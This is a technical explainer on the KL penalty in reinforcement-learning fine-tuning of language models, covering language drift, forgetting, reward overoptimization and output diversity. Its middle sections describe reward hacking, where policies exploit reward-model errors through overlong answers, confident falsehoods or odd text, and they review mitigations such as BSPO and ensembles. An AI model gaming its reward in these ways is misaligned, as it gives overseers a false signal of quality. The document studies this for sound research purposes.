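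Korbak and colleagues list similar failures in translation, summarization, story generation, video captioning, dialogue, code generation and attempts to remove bias from language models. The output became less fluent and more repetitive, and its entropy fell. All of these cases date from 2022 or earlier, and many of the rewards were crude. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the summarization work used ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a human-written summary, and the story generator used a detector of plot events.

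Researchers call this problem language drift when it occurs in agents that talk or translate to complete a task. For instance, two negotiating agents may earn reward only for the deal they reach. If they start using English words in a private sense that both can interpret, the reward doesn't fall, because the deal is just as good.

Such text can score well for two reasons. The reward may leave out fluency, as with the negotiators. Even a perfectly accurate sentiment score does this, because a string of praise words is positive whether or not it is fluent. Alternatively, the reward model may be meant to measure overall quality but score gibberish arbitrarily, if a fluent model wrote all the responses in its training data. In both cases, only the KL penalty counts against the text.

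A rough calculation shows how strongly the KL penalty discourages gibberish. If the policy always writes the same 24-token continuation, and the reference model gives each token a probability of 1 in 50,000, about what a random choice from GPT-2's vocabulary would give, the log-ratio is about 260 nats. At β = 0.03, the penalty is 7.8 points. If each token instead has a probability of 1 in 10, as in fluent text, the penalty is 1.7 points. When the reward has a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's samples, the gibberish needs a reward about six standard deviations higher than the fluent text's to offset its larger penalty.

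### Readability in recent models

Recent models trained with verifiable rewards seem much less likely to produce gibberish. Lambert shows a run without a KL penalty that started directly from the base version of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, which he describes as healthy. The starting models are stronger than GPT-2, and the reward itself gives fluency some protection because a policy that writes nonsense is unlikely to reach a correct final answer.

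Milder problems persist. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, a study of models that take images and text, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) subtracted half a point from the reward for any response under 20 words to stop the policy from collapsing into degenerate short answers. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a large model it trained directly from a base model with verifiable rewards, mixed languages in its reasoning and was often hard to read. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the successor, R1.

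DeepSeek's published objective for R1-Zero includes a KL term, but a KL penalty is poorly suited to preventing mixed languages. If the reference model gives a switch of language a probability of 1%, a policy that always switches adds only 4.6 nats, or 0.09 points of reward at β = 0.02. Continuing in the new language then adds almost no penalty, because the reference model also continues in the new language once the text has switched. A checker that grades only the final answer doesn't penalize the switch either.

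### The regressions in InstructGPT

Skills that the reward does not measure were harder to keep. Ouyang and colleagues found that after RLHF, even with the KL penalty, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, a loss they call an "alignment tax". Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP (answering questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation), and French-to-English translation.

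Ouyang and colleagues raised β as high as 2, a hundred times their usual value, but this did not fully restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward on validation prompts. Measuring the KL from the original GPT-3 instead of the supervised model gave similar results.

A different addition worked better. They mixed the reinforcement learning updates with ordinary pretraining updates, which adds the following term to the objective:

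$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

Here $z$ is a piece of text from the pretraining data and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the term. The mixture greatly reduced the regressions, and labelers liked the resulting responses just as much.

The likely reason is that the two terms apply to different text. The penalty averages the KL over the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. Among the related prompts used for the reward model, about 46% asked for open-ended writing, but only 2.6% asked questions about a supplied text and 1.9% asked the model to extract information. A policy can therefore get much worse at reading comprehension without adding much to the average KL. The pretraining term lowers the objective whenever the policy makes ordinary internet text less likely, regardless of what customers ask for.

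The comparison is with GPT-3, so some of the loss may also have come from the supervised fine-tuning that preceded reinforcement learning. A penalty toward the supervised model can't restore a skill that model had already lost.

### KL on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

The InstructGPT result suggests that KL on the training prompts is a poor guide to what a model forgets elsewhere. By contrast, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) claims that the forward KL from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicts forgetting well, and that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it keeps this KL small.

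They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared SFT with reinforcement learning that used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (programming), and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

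Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. Comparing only one model per method would have been misleading, because a higher learning rate usually increases both learning and forgetting. As accuracy on the new task rose, earlier abilities stayed almost unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), most steeply after training on mathematics.

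The best-known number from the paper, an R² of 0.96 between forgetting and forward KL, comes from a small image classifier, though Lambert's lecture quotes it as a general result. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the classifier on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different policies could reach perfect accuracy.

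| Measure of change | R² with forgetting in the small classifier |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The reverse KL, which RLHF penalizes, comes very close to the forward KL, although Shenfeld and colleagues write that no other measure does. For the language models, the R² was 0.71, which is still a strong relationship but leaves more room for other causes.

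The digit task also shows how SFT can move a model needlessly. Before the extra training, the network had learned to assign equal probability to each of the five even digits when shown an even digit. One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0. Matching those labels moves the network by a reverse KL of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, without improving accuracy. Reinforcement learning rewards any even digit, so the reward does not favor a change from the original distribution.

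Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SFT labels chosen to give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this small setting, forgetting therefore depended on the distribution the network learned rather than on the algorithm itself.

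### Why on-policy training stays close

Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two main ways. It trains on the policy's own samples, and it lowers the probability of bad responses as well as raising that of good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Raises good responses only | Also lowers bad responses |
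|---|---|---|
| Policy's own samples | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed responses from other models | SFT | SimPO |

GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, the two methods that used the policy's own samples, behaved alike, and both reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL and less forgetting than SFT or SimPO. This is good evidence that on-policy data matters more than negative examples, at least for one small model and one task.

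A short calculation gives the reason. Suppose the original model answers correctly with probability $p$, and let $q$ be any policy that always answers correctly. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)-\ln p.$$

The first term on the right is zero when $q$ keeps the original model's relative probabilities among correct answers, so the smallest possible KL is $-\ln p$. For a model that is right 10% of the time, that is 2.3 nats. Sampling from the model and keeping only the correct answers gives the distribution with this minimum KL, and on-policy training repeats a version of that step with each batch. SFT on another model's answers moves the policy toward that other model's style and choice of solutions, which can be much further from the original model.

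Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients converge to the closest policy with perfect reward, but only under conditions that neural networks generally do not meet. Training can miss that policy, as the collapse in Dymetman's toy experiment shows.

### Tests on other models and tasks

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown number puzzle, then tested each on the other tasks as well as on mathematics and safety. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on Countdown, SFT raised its Countdown accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average on the other tests by 36.4 points. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tests. The same SFT run reduced the model's win rate against GPT-4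 on AlpacaEval from 41.6% to zero, while the GRPO run left it at 42.0%.

But Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27) across all their models, methods and tasks. Their results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B include cases where the link does not hold. "Self-SFT" trains on correct answers written by the initial model, while "SFT" uses answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

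| Training task | Self-SFT: KL, drop elsewhere | SFT: KL, drop elsewhere | GRPO: KL, drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.0, 3.0 points | 47.8, 6.2 points | 1.5, 0.6 points |
| General knowledge | 3.0, 14.0 points | 9.2, 11.9 points | 0.4, 0.5 points |
| Countdown | 896.1, 19.5 points | 846.6, 29.5 points | 34.9, 0.9 points |

In every row, GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest drop, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. The prediction fails across rows. A KL of 3.0 on general knowledge came with a loss of 14 points, while a KL of 34.9 on Countdown came with a loss of less than one. KL on the new task may therefore help compare training runs on the same task, but no single value is safe for all tasks. The two fits are not directly comparable, because 0.71 comes from a curved fit to one 3-billion-parameter model and 0.52 is a linear correlation across several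 models.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning also causes forgetting comes from Luo and colleagues. They objected that earlier tests used either old datasets, which the models might have seen in pretraining, or only one narrow task. They trained Qwen3-VL models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions and financial charts. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on outside benchmarks fell from 59.5 to between 50.9 and 53.1, depending on which of three reinforcement learning methods they used. As in the earlier results, SFT caused more forgetting, lowering the average to 44.9.

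GRPO raised the model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 56.9 to 65.1. But it lowered the score on RealWorldQA, which asks about photographs of everyday scenes, from 68.2 to 47.6. A lower score doesn't always mean the model has lost an ability. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a model may also fail a benchmark because training changed the format of its answers.

A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests one reason why results differ. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate bell curves, and gave the policy one bell curve for each. Minimizing the reverse KL moved the policy's second curve to the new task and left the first almost unchanged, but the first changed more when the second had to move farther. Tasks unfamiliar to the model, like those Luo and colleagues selected, may require a long move.

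*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves that when old and new behaviors are well separated, reverse-KL updates disturb the old behavior only by an exponentially small amount. The proof assumes that the target distribution explicitly retains the old behavior, but a reward for a new task does not guarantee such a target on old prompts.

### Whether the penalty or on-policy sampling protects abilities

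The runs in *RL's Razor* had little forgetting without any KL penalty, so the penalty can't be necessary for that result. Luo and colleagues misread the paper as crediting the penalty. Chen and colleagues tested this directly by running GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The balance between learning and forgetting was similar, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the current model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch, which supports the explanation that on-policy data limits forgetting.

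Luo and colleagues likewise found that the penalty gave no consistent benefit across model sizes and slowed learning on new tasks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on the five tasks at the end of training was 52.2% with the penalty and 48.5% without it. Nearly all the difference came from the navigation task, where accuracy was 32.7% with and 15.3% without. The model did better without the penalty on two of the other four tasks.

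They explain the weak effect by the prompts on which training computes the KL. For a reward with range $B$, standard inequalities limit how much an old task's average reward can change:

$$\big|\text{change in old-task reward}\big|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old task}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

The KL here is the forward KL for whole responses, averaged over the old task's prompts. If it is 0.02 nats, accuracy on the old task can change by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, the bound is 100 points, so it no longer limits the change. A penalty on the new task's prompts gives such a bound only if the two sets of prompts are similar. This agrees with the InstructGPT result, where adding a loss on pretraining text succeeded and increasing β did not.

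Prompts from earlier tasks are often unavailable, so Luo and colleagues instead restrained the weights that had moved most during those tasks. This kept the KL on old tasks low and raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3%. Restraining a random set of weights gave 56.2%.

The penalty has a clearer effect when training is not on-policy. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics or programming and measured changes in behaviors such as refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and following instructions. For two 3-billion-parameter models, plain SFT changed these measures by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Adding a KL penalty reduced the change to 3.8 points at β = 0.1 and 2.3 at β = 0.5. The penalty reversed some improvements as well as some damage, because it pulls the model toward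 its earlier behavior whether or not that behavior was better.

Reinforcement learning changed the measures less than SFT did, even when SFT included the KL penalty. But Elcock and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning runs as anchored by KL too, so these runs don't show how much of the protection came from the penalty and how much from on-policy sampling. Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues do separate the two, and their results favor on-policy sampling as the explanation.

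That conclusion applies to verifiable rewards and may not carry over to RLHF. Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* tested a learned reward. InstructGPT trained on its own samples, with a penalty, and still got worse on several benchmarks. When a reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, there is nothing more to gain once the policy answers correctly, but a learned reward can almost always go a little higher, so training can keep changing the policy.

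## Reward hacking and what the penalty does to it

With a learned reward, training may eventually raise the score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of improving the responses. Researchers call this reward hacking, and limiting it is one of the penalty's main purposes.

Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to demonstrate the problem. They trained summarizers to different KLs from the supervised model and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. As the KL grew, people preferred the model's summaries more often at first, then less often, although the reward model predicted that their preference would keep rising. Each KL tested requires new human comparisons, so repeating the experiment for many reward models would be very expensive.

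### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a second reward model in place of people. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as preferred. They held back a tenth of these labels for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

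One of their prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 samples is "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is a sentence about the swirling cloud of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results on single prompts are erratic, though. The best of 30,000 samples is about potholes, and its gold score is slightly higher than the sponge's, so the gold model's scores are imperfect too.

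Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises and then falls along a smooth curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL from the starting policy, and set that policy's average score to zero. The gold scores then fit

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks.

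Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the one for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. The alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

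### Where the gold score peaks

Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives the distance at which further optimization starts to do harm. For best-of-n,

$$a-2bd=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R^*=\frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$a-b\ln d-b=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R^*=b\,d^*.$$

With illustrative constants of $a$ = 0.8 and $b$ = 0.16, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when $d$ = 2.5. This is a KL of about 6 nats, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 samples. For reinforcement learning, illustrative constants of $a$ = 0.45 and $b$ = 0.15 give a peak gold score of 1.11 at $d$ = 7.4, a KL of about 55 nats. Best-of-n loses its whole gain when the KL reaches four times its value at the peak, while reinforcement learning loses its gain at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the peak value.

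Larger proxies were more robust. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because $b$ appears in an exponent, a small decrease in $b$ moves the peak to a much higher KL divergence. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from 55 to 245 nats and raises the gold score there from 1.11 to 1.88.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Proxies trained on fewer than that were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

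### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran these reinforcement learning experiments with β = 0. To test the penalty, they trained the 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size at several values of β. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score, which makes sense if it discourages changes that add KL without adding reward. But the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, with no measurable improvement from the penalty, so the extra proxy score was all error.

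With a larger β, the KL and the gold score both leveled off sooner, and the gold score ended close to the unpenalized run's score at the same KL. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early.

Gao and colleagues observed that the proxy score eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$. If it equals $0.5d$ in the example, the penalized objective is $0.5d-\beta d^2$, which is highest at $d=0.25/\beta$.

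| β | KL at the optimum (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.068 | 14 | 1.84 | 0.94 |
| 0.034 | 54 | 3.68 | 1.11 |
| 0.017 | 216 | 7.35 | 0.69 |
| 0.0085 | 865 | 14.71 | −1.68 |

Doubling β from its best value lowers gold reward by 0.17 points, while halving it lowers gold reward by 0.42. At a quarter of the best value, the policy has the highest proxy score in the table but a lower gold reward than before training. With these constants, a β that is too large is safer than one that is too small.

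The experiment used one policy size and one proxy size, mostly with default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also note that PPO limits each update, which slows the growth of the KL from the starting policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they say they do not know why.

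### KL across different methods

Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it, which is why the peaks in the example are so far apart, at 55 and 6 nats respectively. Best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's responses, whereas each reinforcement learning update starts from the result of the previous one. Without a penalty, the KL in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

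Some of the KL that reinforcement learning adds changes neither the proxy score nor the gold score. A policy can increase KL by changing its wording in ways that don't affect the reward, while a small change in the right place can alter its behavior substantially. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare how strongly different algorithms have optimized a reward. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher peak gold score.

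KL tracked overoptimization more consistently within one method than across methods. When trained against the same proxy, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less.

### Does the penalty only slow reward hacking?

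Gao's result supports a more general argument that the penalty postpones reward hacking without changing its nature. The penalty depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to a text, so it contains no information about where the reward model is wrong. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and the reward model overrates one of them, the penalized objective favors the overrated one at every β. Changing β alters how far the policy moves toward it.

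A KL penalty can do more than postpone reward hacking, because the optimal policy under the penalty is at a finite KL from the reference model. In Gao's runs with larger penalties, the KL stopped growing. If it stops before the gold score peaks, further training need not do harm. Whether it stops that early depends on the reward model and β.

The argument also assumes that the two responses are equally probable under the reference model, which is often false. Gibberish incurs a much larger penalty than fluent text, so the penalty affects which errors the policy exploits. It works much better against errors that involve strange text than against those that involve fluent text, such as a confident falsehood or a needlessly long answer. Gao's policies started from a supervised model and learned from a general reward model, so perhaps most of the errors they exploited involved fluent text.

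Several results that appear to show a strong benefit from the penalty are compatible with it acting only as early stopping. Ouyang and colleagues got their best human ratings at an intermediate β, as one would expect if the gold score peaks and then falls. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the larger reward model worked with a lower β, which agrees with Gao's finding that larger proxy reward models are more robust.

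In the most dramatic recent case, Ackermann and colleagues saw accuracy collapse without the penalty when another language model judged the answers. But the runs with and without the penalty could reach different KLs. Refuting the early-stopping account would require showing that a penalized policy earns a higher gold reward than an unpenalized one at the same KL.

### When the reward model stops being reliable

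Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain why gold scores fall. Suppose the proxy score $\hat r$ is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with a given proxy score, the average gold score is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm{gold}}\mid\hat r]=\hat r\;\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{gold}}^2}{\sigma_{\mathrm{gold}}^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2}.$$

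If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score. It never falls, although errors with heavier tails can behave differently. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline they observed to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length when extra length no longer improves the answers.

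Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested this explanation more directly. They gave each proxy a second output that predicts the next token in the reward model's training responses. They called a response unsupported if this output assigned any of its tokens a probability near zero. Unsupported responses became more common as PPO continued.

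They paired each response with one from the initial model and checked whether the proxy and gold models gave the same one the higher score. In three runs, the two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs when the responses were supported, about as often as on ordinary test data. Agreement fell to 58% to 62% when the responses were unsupported, not much better than chance. This is good evidence that reward models fail on unfamiliar text, though some of the difference could come from length, because longer responses have more chances to contain an unusual token.

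Their remedy, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), replaces PPO's estimate of the expected reward with a very low value (−15 in their experiments) whenever the last token had a probability below 0.0001 in the reward model's data. Other tokens keep their normal estimates.

BSPO and the KL penalty can treat the same token differently. If a token has a probability of 1% under both the reference model and the reward model's data, a policy that always chooses it incurs a KL of 4.6 nats at that position, but BSPO does not penalize it. If a token has a probability of 50% under the reference model and almost zero under the reward model's data, always choosing it adds only 0.7 nats, but BSPO strongly discourages it.

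Dai and colleagues compared the methods in a setup like Gao's, with newer models. Their gold reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which labeled 30,000 pairs to train proxy reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and its gold score kept rising during training. Most of the other methods, which included PPO with a KL penalty, overoptimized.

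They also varied the penalty's coefficient. With the penalty, the gold score rose consistently only while the policy stayed fairly close to the reference model, whereas BSPO avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences. The penalty did reduce excess length, one of the most common forms of reward hacking. Without it, PPO's responses approached the maximum length.

These results extend Gao and colleagues' finding that changing β didn't change the gold score at a given KL. BSPO did change that score, because it altered which responses the policy moved toward. Wang and colleagues' transformed reward also earned better ratings at every KL. The evidence for both methods comes from the papers that proposed them, and competing methods may have received less tuning. BSPO's published algorithm also keeps a KL penalty, so it is better seen as an addition to the penalty than as a replacement.

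### How much optimization the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL of $K$ and $M$ comparisons, no policy can gain more than

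$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from $K$ is the familiar square root of KL. The other limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and a policy cannot do better on average than to choose the best of these.

If every response were relevant ($p$ = 1), 600 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 would allow 5.2. The bound stops rising with KL at 7.1 nats in the first case and 13.3 in the second. A β that suits a reward model trained on little data would therefore be unnecessarily strict for one trained on much more, although the useful KL grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

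To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses from a fixed model for each of 128 test prompts, then found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach at any n. They repeated this with the tilted reference, which they approximated by reweighting the same responses.

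With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward under best-of-n, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\ln M$ and 80.3% for one in $\sqrt{M}$. The first two fits were too close to tell apart, but $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit significantly better with the two larger proxies. Best-of-n and the tilted reference gave nearly the same results.

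The experiment supports the claim that returns from more preference data diminish very quickly. It provides less evidence about the penalty during training, because Aouad and colleagues reweighted 8,192 samples instead of training a policy. Reweighting that many samples cannot produce a KL above about 9 nats, while reinforcement learning often reaches much higher values.

The theory does not explain overoptimization either. Its proofs use a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so average gold reward rises exactly as much as average proxy reward. The bound explains why gold reward stops improving, but for it to decline, the proxy must be systematically wrong about the responses the policy comes to prefer.

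### Ensembles, early stopping and fresh comparisons

An ensemble of reward models adds information that the KL penalty lacks, which is how much the models disagree about a response. The usual approach is to train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and lower the reward where they disagree. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, while uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average score minus a multiple of the variance.

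Suppose four reward models score a response 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 0.4. The worst-case reward is 0.4. The average is 1.6 and the variance is 0.485, so subtracting the variance with a coefficient of 1 gives an uncertainty-weighted reward of about 1.1. A KL penalty would subtract the same amount whether the models agreed or not. But if all four wrongly score the response 2.0, neither ensemble method lowers the reward, and models trained on the same data are likely to share some errors. Running four reward models also takes more compute than running one.

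Dai and colleagues tested ensembles of four reward models. In their synthetic experiments, responses grew almost to the maximum length with the uncertainty-weighted version, as they did with PPO alone, but stayed shorter with the worst-case version. In a more realistic test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o to judge the final responses. The table shows how often each policy beat the initial model.

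| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The proxy reward rose throughout training for all three methods. The ensemble prevented most of the decline but added little improvement. This test had no separate run for the KL penalty, so it does not show whether the penalty or the ensemble works better.

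The PPO run illustrates a limit of early stopping. Ending it at step 79 would have avoided the later damage, but the policy was then barely better than the initial model. Early stopping can only select the best policy a run produces, which may still be poor. By Gao's account, the same limit applies to choosing β.

Early stopping and the KL penalty differ less in practice than they may seem to, because developers need a measure of quality other than the proxy reward to choose either a checkpoint or β. Early stopping needs no reference model during training, and one run provides many checkpoints to choose from. Once a good β is known, however, the penalty has the advantage because it can keep the policy close to the reference model in a similar run without constant evaluation.

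The same proxy score can correspond to different levels of quality, even when the KL is also controlled, so a threshold on the proxy reward cannot reliably replace those evaluations. Constrained PPO, another method in Dai's comparison, uses trial runs to find the proxy score at which the gold score starts to fall, then holds the policy at that score while minimizing the KL. Dai and colleagues set the threshold conservatively and kept the proxy score close to it, but the gold score continued to change.

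Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the reward model's errors directly. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score rises by $b\,d\ln k$. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the score at $d$ = 7.4 from 1.11 to about 2.6. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and it cannot hold for every $k$, because the predicted gain grows without limit. It also assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, which requires enough comparisons of the current policy's responses in every round.

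## Diversity of outputs

Responses may become too similar even when training avoids reward hacking and every response is good. Developers hoped the KL penalty would prevent this as well, but the evidence that it does is mixed, partly because diversity can mean several things.

### Within a prompt, across prompts and token by token

A model's answers can vary when the same prompt is repeated, and they can vary across different prompts. A model can easily lose one kind of variety while keeping most of the other. For example, a model that always tells the same joke when asked for one, but answers other requests normally, has no variety within that prompt and nearly normal variety across prompts. A model that opens every answer with the same compliment has lost some variety across prompts.

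Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token. Its sum over a response, averaged over responses, equals the entropy $H(\pi)$ in the KL penalty. But it measures variety in wording, not in ideas. A policy that always gives the same medical advice but makes ten independent choices between two equally likely synonyms can write 1,024 different responses, and its entropy is 6.9 nats. A policy that recommends surgery half the time and advises against it the other half, with one fixed wording for each recommendation, has an entropy of only 0.7 nats. The KL penalty has the same limitation, because it compares the probabilities of exact token sequences.

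### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the variety of outputs within and across prompts. They trained LLaMA 7B (2023) to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO on a learned reward at β = 0.05. They also applied best-of-16 to the SFT model. To measure variety within a prompt, they drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, scored the variety in each set and averaged the scores. To measure variety across prompts, they took one summary of each post and scored all 500 together.

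They used three scores:

- Distinct n-grams counts the different sequences of one to five words in a set, with a correction for length.
- The Sentence-BERT score converts each text into a vector that represents its meaning, and is 1 minus the average similarity between vectors.
- The NLI (natural language inference) score uses a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. More contradictions and fewer implications give a higher score.

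RLHF greatly reduced the variety of outputs for a single prompt on the first two scores, but made no meaningful difference on the NLI score. Across prompts, the RLHF model's outputs were only slightly less varied than the SFT model's, and best-of-16 outputs were about as varied as the SFT model's, or more so, on the first two scores.

Kirk and colleagues plotted these LLaMA results but gave exact numbers for OPT, an older family of models. The table shows results for the OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters, for which best-of-n used 64 samples.

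| | SFT | RLHF | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a prompt: distinct n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | – |
| Within a prompt: Sentence-BERT | 0.45 | 0.06 | – |
| Within a prompt: NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | – |
| Across prompts: distinct n-grams | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Across prompts: Sentence-BERT | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Across prompts: NLI | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The policy scored 0.07 on distinct n-grams, so it wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, despite the KL penalty. Sixteen copies of one summary would score roughly 0.06, because only about a sixteenth of their n-grams would be distinct. The policy's summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's.

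Kirk and colleagues consider the small loss of diversity across prompts in LLaMA the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's answers to different prompts more alike. The OPT results suggest the effect is less general. The smallest OPT model had a clearly lower Sentence-BERT diversity score after RLHF (0.63) than after SFT (0.73), but this gap had disappeared at 6.7 billion parameters.

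The best-of-n results suggest that the reward model alone does not remove variety across prompts. But best-of-16 can move at most 1.84 nats from the SFT model, and PPO probably moved much further, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

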